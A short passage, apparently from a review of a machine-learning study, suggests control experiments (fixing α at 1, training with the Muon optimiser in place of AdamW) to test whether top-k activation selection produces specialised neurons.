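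A simple control would be to keep α at 1 in their formula throughout training. This would preserve f and AdamW but never drop an activation, so any remaining difference in token entropy would come from selection. Training a second pair of models with an optimiser that preserves rotational symmetry, such as Muon, would test whether top-k still produces specialised neurons without AdamW.
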